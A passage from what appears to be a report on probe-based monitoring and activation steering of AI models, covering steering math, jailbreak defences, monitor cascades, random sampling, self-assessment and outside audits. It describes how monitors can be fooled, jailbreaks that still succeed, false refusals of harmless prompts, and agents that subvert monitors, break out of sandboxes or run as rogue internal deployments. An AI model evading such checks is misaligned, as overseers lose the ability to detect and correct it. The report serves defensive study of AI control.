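The first example in the report had h = (0.4, −1.2, 2.0), w = (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) and b = −1, which gave a score of z = 1. To lower the score by 2, to a target of −1, the system divides 2 by ‖w‖², which is 3.5, and subtracts the result, about 0.57, times w from h. The activation becomes about (−0.46, −1.49, 1.43).

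*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) proves that this is the smallest change that reaches the target. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent rule to set the steering strength from the probe's score.

This correction gives every flagged activation a new score of −m, whether the model goes on to refuse, comply or write nonsense, so the probe can no longer rank the corrected cases. A constant push would preserve the order of the scores, and an operator could recover the originals by adding back the amount subtracted. If a dashboard shows that all flagged replies now score −m, that confirms only that the software did the subtraction correctly.

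The score from before the correction is still informative, and an operator should keep it. After the system corrects one token, though, the scores of later tokens partly reflect that correction, because the model draws on earlier activations as it writes. Moving the probe to a later layer is of limited help, because layers mostly add to the activation they receive. Some of the correction therefore carries through and can lower the score there even if the behaviour hasn't changed.

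Cheng and Amo Alonso guarantee only where the activation ends up, and acknowledge that guaranteeing anything about the text would require rigid assumptions. Someone therefore has to examine what the model wrote. They measure the text's toxicity with a separate classifier, but the same classifier labelled the probe's training examples. The probe may have learnt the classifier's mistakes, and this test would not reveal them. A better check would be to run stored flagged prompts with and without steering, and have graders who don't know the probe's scores compare the replies.

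### Predicting a behaviour and causing it

Steering a model's activations to lower a probe's score may not change the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. For example, steering against the earlier probe that had learnt to detect short programs could make the model write longer programs that still cheat.

Lee and Kondor use the term "probe-invisible subspace" for the directions that a set of probes cannot detect. For one linear probe on an activation with 4,096 entries, this subspace consists of the 4,095 dimensions at right angles to the probe's weight vector, w. If the behaviour depends on any of these dimensions, pushing the activation along w does not change that part of the behaviour.

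Lee and Kondor's theory also implies that a probe's scores do not determine which way to push the activations. Suppose w = (1, 1), so the correction moves both entries equally. Measuring the first entry in units a tenth the size makes its values ten times larger, and cutting its weight to 0.1 keeps every score the same. But the formula now moves the second entry ten times as far as the first in the new units, or a hundred times as far in the old ones. The "smallest" correction therefore depends on the choice of units, and because the scores are the same in both, they can't show which units are right for changing behaviour.

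In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They found a direction that separated the cases where the model gave in from those where it kept its answer, then removed that direction from the activations at every layer to test whether it caused the behavior as well as predicting it.

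Removing the direction in Qwen2.5-7B, where its AUROC was 0.778, made the model switch to a wrong answer 4.8 percentage points less often, a reduction of about a quarter. Removing it had no detectable effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where its AUROC was 0.710, just above the 0.70 threshold that the researchers had set in advance for a usable direction. There was also no detectable effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the direction fell below that threshold.

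Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how well a direction predicts a behaviour indicates whether it helps cause that behaviour. This is plausible, but they tested only three models, and the confidence interval for the smallest model includes a reduction as large as the 4.8 points found in Qwen2.5-7B. Even the successful intervention left about three-quarters of the behaviour in place.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction to make answers more accurate, including using the weights of a probe that predicted success. The outputs changed, but none of the directions consistently improved accuracy on new questions. One trained adapter raised the reward during training but did no better than a random push on 12 held-out tasks. These tests were small, and accuracy is hard to steer because a signal that an answer is wrong doesn't supply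 the right one. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier findings that some concepts are "anti-steerable", meaning that steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives the best evidence on the other side. Across five models and 24 families of concepts, a measure of how well a concept can be read linearly from the activations correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how strongly steering worked. The paper's explanation is that steering works when the steering vector aligns with the projection the model uses to turn activations into words. An ordinary probe learns its own weights, which may not align with that projection, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that steering with it will work.

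### Results on harmful requests

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. A constant push had raised refusals of both kinds, but the triggered push mostly affected the harmful ones:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
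| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

These are large gains for a method that trains no weights, and false refusals are about as rare as in two safety-trained Llama models on the same prompts. But the false refusals would still matter on a busy service. If 100 out of a million exchanges are harmful, the Qwen figures imply about 45 more refusals of harmful requests and about 22,000 more of harmless ones.

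CAST's trigger can also miss a reply that turns harmful partway through if the prompt looked harmless. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the standard implementation checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt.

Chen and colleagues tested the polytope method, which can correct each token, against nine kinds of attack. They also trained an ordinary neural network to classify the same activations and used it to steer in place of the polytope method.

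| Model | Attacks that succeeded, before and after polytope steering | Accuracy of the polytope as a classifier | Accuracy of the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.92% → 0.26% | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.77% → 3.25% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.57% → 11.81% | 84.0% | 87.6% |

The ordinary network was the better classifier on all three models, but steering with it gave weaker protection. A developer who chose between the detectors by accuracy would have chosen the worse one for steering.

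Polytope steering barely changed scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ministral's score went from 63.4% to 63.3%. Using the same polytope to reject requests outright lowered the score to 28.5%. The polytope must have flagged many ordinary exam questions, and steering did far less damage to the score than refusing to answer them.

The attack figures warrant more caution. Chen and colleagues report that under many attacks, steering made Ministral's output incoherent. This counts as a successful defence because incoherent text is useless to an attacker, but a legitimate user whose request triggered the probes might also receive it. The attacks were also not designed to defeat the steering.

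*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tests a triggered correction on two larger models, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The axis is a direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other characters it can play. When an activation moves too far towards the other characters, the system moves it back to a fixed minimum along the axis. On jailbreaks that ask the model to play a harmful character, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. The jailbreaks had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without the correction, so roughly 26% to 35% would still succeed with it.

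The axis measures distance from the assistant persona, which is related to harm but distinct from it. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, though the demon gives more harmful answers, so the correction would pull a user's harmless angel back towards the assistant about as much as it would the demon. It would also alter many ordinary replies, because the researchers set the minimum near the assistant's average.

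### Side effects

Steering a model towards one behaviour usually changes others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards about 50 behaviours each and had another model grade the replies on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and graded behaviours showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects on average for each behaviour steered. The typical side effect was a change of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects come from the particular directions used rather than from disturbing the model in general.

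The effects were often asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No measure of similarity between the two directions could predict both results, because it gives the same number whichever direction the developer steers along.

Steering can weaken a model's safety as a side effect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) audited six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the behaviour targeted, steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks by as much as 57% or lowered it by as much as 50%. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, steering towards "self-awareness" raised the share of harmful requests answered from 4% to 42%, and to 80% with a simple jailbreak added. Without a jailbreak, most changes were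 under 15 percentage points.

The two studies disagree about whether a developer can predict this damage. Li and colleagues found that a push harms safety when it points away from the model's refusal direction. In five of the six models, the angle between the two explained at least 85% of the variation under one type of jailbreak, and removing the part of the push that overlapped with refusal reduced the effect. Ong and colleagues did not find this relationship in their models, and warn that a small overlap with a safety direction is not evidence that steering is safe. They tested many more behaviours and used ordinary and borderline prompts instead of jailbreaks, which may explain the difference. Their forecasting method estimates how a push will travel through later layers. It correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in only 68% to 78% of cases,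 so a developer still has to measure refusal directly.

Steering only when necessary harms the output on fewer inputs. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (Jana, Mittal and Singh, 2026) describes a method that corrects an image-captioning model only when its attention to the image drops below a threshold. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 47.8% to 40.0%, while a method that intervened at every step lowered it to 44.3%. The always-on method added a giraffe statue and a boat to a correct description of people flying kites. The selective method ran at 80% of normal speed.

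Steering only when the probe fires does not reduce side effects in the cases it flags. If steering against deception also weakens refusal, as some steering does, it will weaken refusal in exactly the conversations the probe flags as suspicious.

### Steering compared with training on Mistral 7B

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares two steering methods with two training methods on Mistral 7B. The steering methods are a constant push to the activations and Chen and colleagues' projection with 16 probes. The training methods are fine-tuning against updated probes and DPO. All four methods use the same sets of 500, 750, 1,000 or 5,000 pairs of harmful and benign replies.

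At every data size, fine-tuning against probes made the model less harmful than either steering method did for the same loss of general ability. It also beat DPO at the smaller sizes and roughly matched it with 5,000 pairs. A language model, not the probe, again did the grading.

In a separate test with direct harmful requests, DPO on 750 preference pairs cut Mistral's harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.15. But when the attacker supplied the opening words of the reply, the score was still 0.66 after DPO, compared with 0.03 after fine-tuning with an updated linear probe. That test did not include steering.

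The comparison is a fair reason to prefer training when a developer wants a lasting change in one model and can retrain it. It is less informative about probe-triggered steering in general, because the constant push acted on every input and so lacked the main advantage of a method like CAST, and because both kinds of steering acted at a single layer of a single model. The projection was also slow, taking 100 optimisation steps in the Mistral experiment for each token whose activation had to be moved back inside the region. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), a follow-up to Chen and colleagues' work, reports that checking whether an activation is inside the region takes less than a millisecond, but that figure does not cover moving it back.

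### The best case for steering, and what happens when the probe is wrong

Steering has some advantages over training. An operator can switch it off immediately, use it for only some customers, or change its strength without producing a new model. Steering can also leave unflagged replies unchanged. As with blocking, the model can't learn to evade the probe unless developers later train on the affected replies.

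Steering continues to affect the model after the moment that triggered it. Jana and colleagues apply their correction at a point where the model stores the result and uses it for every later token. The words written under steering also stay in the conversation. If the model is an agent and deletes a file because of the steering, switching the steering off will not restore the file.

If the probe misses a harmful case, the system does nothing and the behaviour goes ahead, as with any other use of a probe. If the probe detects only a correlate of the behaviour, steering corrects the probe's score without stopping the behaviour, so the problem appears to be solved.

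A false alarm changes a good answer, and a larger error in the score produces a larger push. In the worked example, the harmful activation got a push of length (z + m)/‖w‖, or about 1.07. Suppose a model update raises every score by 2, as in the earlier example of a threshold that fails. A harmless activation that used to score −0.5, below a cut-off of zero, now scores 1.5 and gets a push of about 1.34, which is more than the harmful activation got before the update.

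*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) describes a method that detects from the activations whether an argument is valid, then pushes them in one direction if it is and in the opposite direction if it isn't. This raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters by up to 15 percentage points. But whenever the detector is wrong, the method pushes the model towards the wrong answer, which is worse than not steering it.

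Users can report a mistaken block more easily than a mistaken steering intervention. They know when a request is refused and can complain or rephrase it, but they have no way of telling that a probe made an answer slightly vaguer or less accurate.

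## Whether the surrounding system can contain a probe's errors

A probe that makes mistakes can still be useful if other safeguards catch them. But if a later reviewer sees only the cases the probe flags, it can reverse false alarms but can't catch the harmful cases the probe misses.

### Two thresholds instead of one

In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, the probe by itself accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one. A language model classifies only the prompts that score in between.

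The share of harmful cases that the whole system catches is

catch rate = H + M·r

Here H is the share of harmful cases that score at or above the upper threshold, M is the share that score between the thresholds, and r is the share of those middle cases that the language model flags. The same formula gives the false positive rate when H, M and r describe harmless cases.

A simpler cascade has only the lower threshold, and the language model decides every case above it. To compare the two designs, suppose 5% of harmful cases score low, 35% fall in the middle and 60% score high. For harmless cases, the shares are 92%, 7.9% and 0.1%. The language model catches 90% of the harmful cases it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. With a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, the results would be:

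| Design | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Exchanges the language model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 85.5 | about 800 | about 80,000 |
| Two thresholds | 91.5 | about 1,790 | about 79,000 |

With the upper threshold, the system catches six harmful cases that the language model would have wrongly cleared, but it also raises about 990 more false alarms. That trade-off may be worthwhile for requests about biological weapons but not for requests about computer security, where many of those false alarms would affect legitimate users.

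The Gemini cascade, which sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. This can happen because Flash also makes mistakes on prompts that are easy for the probe. For instance, Flash flagged about 20% of harmless multi-turn security conversations, while the selected probe flagged about 11%. A cascade gains accuracy if it doesn't send Flash the cases where the probe is more reliable.

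The error bars were wide, so the compute saving is better established than the accuracy gain. The cascade that beat Flash with a fiftieth of the compute probably used a different setting. Calls to Flash use nearly all the cascade's compute, so at that level it could send only about 2% of prompts to Flash, assuming those prompts were of typical length.

The worked example may also overstate the language model's accuracy, because cases that are hard for a probe to classify may be hard for a language model too. If the model caught only 70% of the middle cases, the catch rate with two thresholds would fall from 91.5% to 84.5%.

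### What the gate never passes on

With one threshold, the rest of the system examines a case only if the probe flags it. In the example, the probe catches 95% of harmful cases and the language model catches 90% of those, so the system catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. A perfect language model would raise this only to 95%.

The maximum share of harmful prompts the system can catch falls when the probe receives unfamiliar inputs. The selected Gemini probe missed 42% of the new red-team prompts. If a developer used the same threshold and sent only the prompts this probe flagged to later reviewers, the system could catch at most 58% of such prompts, however good those reviewers were.

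A developer can increase the share of harmful exchanges the system can catch by lowering the first stage's threshold. Anthropic points out that its first stage can tolerate more false positives because it escalates exchanges instead of refusing them. But a lower threshold creates more work for the second stage, which limits how far the developer can lower it, so some harmful exchanges will always score below it.

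### Sampling what the probe did not flag

The layered monitoring system that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 can catch some of the activity its probes miss. The language model in the next layer reviews the activity that the probes flag and a random 5% of the activity that they don't. Because OpenAI keeps monitoring results separate from rewards, the monitored model need not learn to evade the probes from this checking.

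A single unflagged incident has only a 5% chance of landing in the sample. For 20 independent incidents, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the reviewer recognises only 80% of the incidents it sees, each incident has a 4% chance of being detected (0.05 × 0.8), and the chance of detecting at least one falls to 56%.

The surrounding system needs to allow for the reviewer's mistakes. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's difficulty with the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. Some transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators spent about $400,000 on using AI to read them, and were still unsure how far to trust the AI's account.

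Sampling would raise the catch rate in the one-threshold example only slightly, from 85.5% to about 85.7%. It is mainly useful for estimating how many incidents the probes miss. If the reviewer finds three real incidents in the sample, and each had a 4% chance of detection, the best estimate is that the probes missed about 75. Finding none doesn't rule out a large number of misses, because even with 73 unflagged incidents there would be a 5% chance of finding none.

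The sample also provides examples of what the probe misses, which the probe's own flags cannot provide. A developer can use these examples to refit the probe. Nobody can avoid a random check by writing text that scores low, because the probe's score does not affect which unflagged activity the system selects.

The calculation assumes that the incidents are independent. If one agent caused all 20 in a single session, and the system sampled whole sessions, the chance of seeing any of them would be 5%. Sampling is therefore much better at catching incidents spread across many sessions than incidents concentrated in one.

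The random sample also uses a lot of compute. If the probes flagged 5% of activity, adding the sample would raise the reviewer's workload from 5% of all activity to 9.75%.

### What tests on past incidents measure

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and red-teams the system. It concluded that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face break-in. That is a good result for the reviewing system, but it does not show how much the probes contributed. The monitor may recognise an attack as soon as it receives the transcript, but in live use the probes or the random sample would first have to pass the transcript on. Even a test of the whole system leaves the probes' contribution unclear if the report gives only the final detection rate, because a detection might have come through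 the random sample.

A developer could measure the probe separately by replaying each incident through the original model and counting how many the probe flags at its normal threshold. A probe that flags 5% of all activity would have to flag well over 5% of incidents to be worth using, since random selection at the same rate would catch about 5%. If the probe flagged 60% of incidents, it would catch 12 times as many as random selection.

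Recorded incidents are also an easier test than they appear, because they include only the incidents somebody noticed. Simulated attacks avoid that bias but cover only misbehaviour their designers thought of. Both kinds of test can find failures, but neither gives a dependable estimate of how many incidents the system misses in ordinary use.

### Asking the model to review its own conversation

Anthropic has a different way of reviewing every exchange with little extra compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

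This resembles the prompted probing described earlier, except that the model writes out a verdict instead of having a probe read one from its activations. It takes little extra compute because the server still holds the intermediate results from processing the conversation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports a figure of under 2% in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*.

In a test on Claude Fable 5 with the false positive rate held to 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had marked as possible misuse. It caught 94% of those most in need of human review. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so a harmful conversation that both missed would not count against self-assessment. They also don't show whether self-assessment is better or worse than the probes in earlier sections, because the conversations and labels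 were different.

Self-assessment seems to improve as models do. 凤凰网 reports a comparison of four model sizes in which the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, at the same false positive rate. When Anthropic removed all examples of fraud from the training data, the model still caught at least 80% of fraud in testing. This suggests that it drew on a general understanding of harm, which would be an advantage over a classifier that needs examples of each kind of harm.

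*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O’Shei, 2026) identifies the main weakness of self-assessment, which is that it relies on the same model that has just been deceived. A separate moderation model may understand less of the conversation, but it is isolated from the prompt that persuaded the main model to cooperate. A probe partly shares the weakness of self-assessment because it reads the activations of the model that the attacker is manipulating. O’Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment and fixed controls that a model cannot bypass.

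The best evidence that self-assessment adds something is that, according to Zhang and colleagues, it has revealed large-scale misuse since June that other methods had not identified. 凤凰网 reports that one investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and that Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, the flags helped identify a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

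### The same detector as a block and as an audit

Anthropic does not use self-assessment to block replies. In a test of live blocking, self-assessment cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. According to 凤凰网, the reduction was not larger because attackers can see which message triggered the block and try another wording.

A detector that is mediocre at blocking harmful attempts can still be excellent for auditing them, partly because users can try more than once. Suppose a detector catches each harmful attempt 78% of the time, independently, and a user tries five times. If the detector blocks the attempts it catches, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71%. If it silently records flags for the operator instead, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.22⁵, or more than 99.9%. A real attacker's attempts are not independent, however, and a wording that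 gets past the detector once may get past it every time.

Grouping flags by account also reduces the number of false alarms that people have to review. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a detector with these error rates would flag 78 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones, too many for people to read. Anthropic's system groups the flags by customer each night and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety team. An account with 50 harmless conversations in a day has about a one-in-7,000 chance of getting five or more false flags. An account with ten harmful conversations has about a 99% chance of getting at least five correct ones.

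Assuming that false flags are independent is optimistic here too. A security company whose employees ask alarming questions all day could collect five false flags in a morning, and a person would have to read the conversations to clear the company.

An audit finds a harmful reply only after the system has sent it. That delay is tolerable for a scam that needs thousands of messages, because the operator can close the account before most of the harm occurs. It is not tolerable for one detailed answer about a biological weapon, so a block that stops some attempts is worth having there even if a persistent user can eventually get past it.

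### Matching the action to the cost of a mistake

A developer can make this choice more systematically. Suppose an action prevents harm worth b when a flag is correct and costs c when it is a false alarm. If the probability that the exchange is harmful is P, the action is worthwhile when P·b is greater than (1 − P)·c, which gives

P > c / (b + c)

The following figures are invented. Stopping a harmful exchange is worth 1,000 units. The second monitor catches 90% of the harmful cases it reads, and steering changes the behaviour in half of the cases where the probe is right.

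| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Harm prevented by a correct flag | Lowest probability of harm that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to a second monitor | 1 | 900 | 0.1% |
| Pause until a person decides | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Block | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Steer | 50 | 500 | 9.1% |

In the report's first example of rare misuse, only 1.8% of the probe's flags were correct. Given the harms in this example, that was enough to justify a second monitor or a pause, but not a block. After the second monitor removed most of the false alarms, about 62% of the remaining flags were correct, and blocking became easy to justify.

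Logging does not fit into the table because it doesn't stop anything as it happens. It takes little compute and makes later investigation possible, so a developer can log interactions even when the probe's score is very low. But logging reduces users' privacy, and the headline in 凤凰网 describes Anthropic's self-assessment as secret, round-the-clock surveillance of users.

Pausing looks attractive here only because the penalty for a false alarm is set at 5. That penalty may be right for an agent about to delete a database, where it is worth waiting a few minutes to avoid an irreversible mistake. For someone chatting with an assistant, a pause of several minutes is nearly as bad as a refusal. Pausing also requires enough people to answer the alarms, and it protects nobody if they approve everything to clear the queue.

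Steering has the most demanding requirement because even a correct flag may not improve behaviour. The 50% success rate is only an illustration, and a developer would need to measure the actual rate for each behaviour.

The same score can also justify different actions depending on what the agent is doing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring, notes that potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of its task. A score that indicates moderate suspicion might justify a log entry while an agent is reading files and a pause when it asks for a password. A developer who sets one threshold for both situations will either interrupt too much harmless work or let too many dangerous actions through.

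Limiting an agent's access reduces harm even when every monitor fails. An agent that cannot reach the internet cannot use it to attack an outside company, whatever its probe score. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) alongside monitoring and safeguards that block actions. The Hugging Face break-in showed that sandboxes can fail too, but a sandbox failure combined with a missed alarm should be rarer than either alone, unless the agent is capable enough to cause both.

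### What an outside evaluator should check

A developer's own tests may leave out difficult cases, so several organisations want outsiders to examine monitoring systems. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) sets out a plan from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Evaluators would work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors. Apollo has announced a pilot with OpenAI.

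One claim is that monitors cover every setting in which the developer uses its models internally. If they miss one, the probe's accuracy is irrelevant there. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a failure on the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people had access to models without the usual classifiers for dangerous weapons. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could look up suspicious exchanges without going back to the raw transcripts.

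An evaluator can test coverage by sending harmless marked messages through every route to a model and checking that each one appears in the monitoring records. Some of the messages should be ones the probe is certain to flag, so that the evaluator can confirm that the alarm reaches someone. A test on stored data would have missed Anthropic's problem, because the classifiers themselves worked.

Apollo's plan also calls for evidence that the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which an AI system operates inside the company without authorisation. For a system that starts with probes, the evaluator should ask for separate results from each stage, measured at the thresholds in use. An overall detection rate of 85.5% could come from a gate that catches 95% of cases and a reviewer that catches 90% of those passed on, or from the reverse, and the developer would need to fix a different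 part in each case. The evaluator should also see the results of the random sampling.

The plan's third claim is that the monitors are trusted. Apollo notes that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may share the faults of the agent it reviews. A linear probe is too simple to have aims, but a language model may have labelled the probe's training data, so an evaluator should check where the labels came from.

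monika_j and Hobbhahn deliberately leave out sandboxes and blocking, and concentrate on whether anyone would notice an agent that subverted its monitor. An evaluator of live probes has to go further. AISI describes monitoring as a way to prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review, so the time between the alarm and the action matters as much as the alarm. If an agent needs ten seconds to send a file and the system needs thirty to stop it, a perfect detector will produce only an accurate record of the loss.

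These checks also go out of date. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some of the decline in monitorability in AISI's tests of new models was faster than expected. A reviewer that relies on an agent's written reasoning may catch less a few months later, even if the probe that runs before it has not changed. Evaluators should therefore repeat the tests, including those of the later stages, for each major model.

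Whether anyone does so is partly up to developers. AISI writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but is not seeking to impose requirements.
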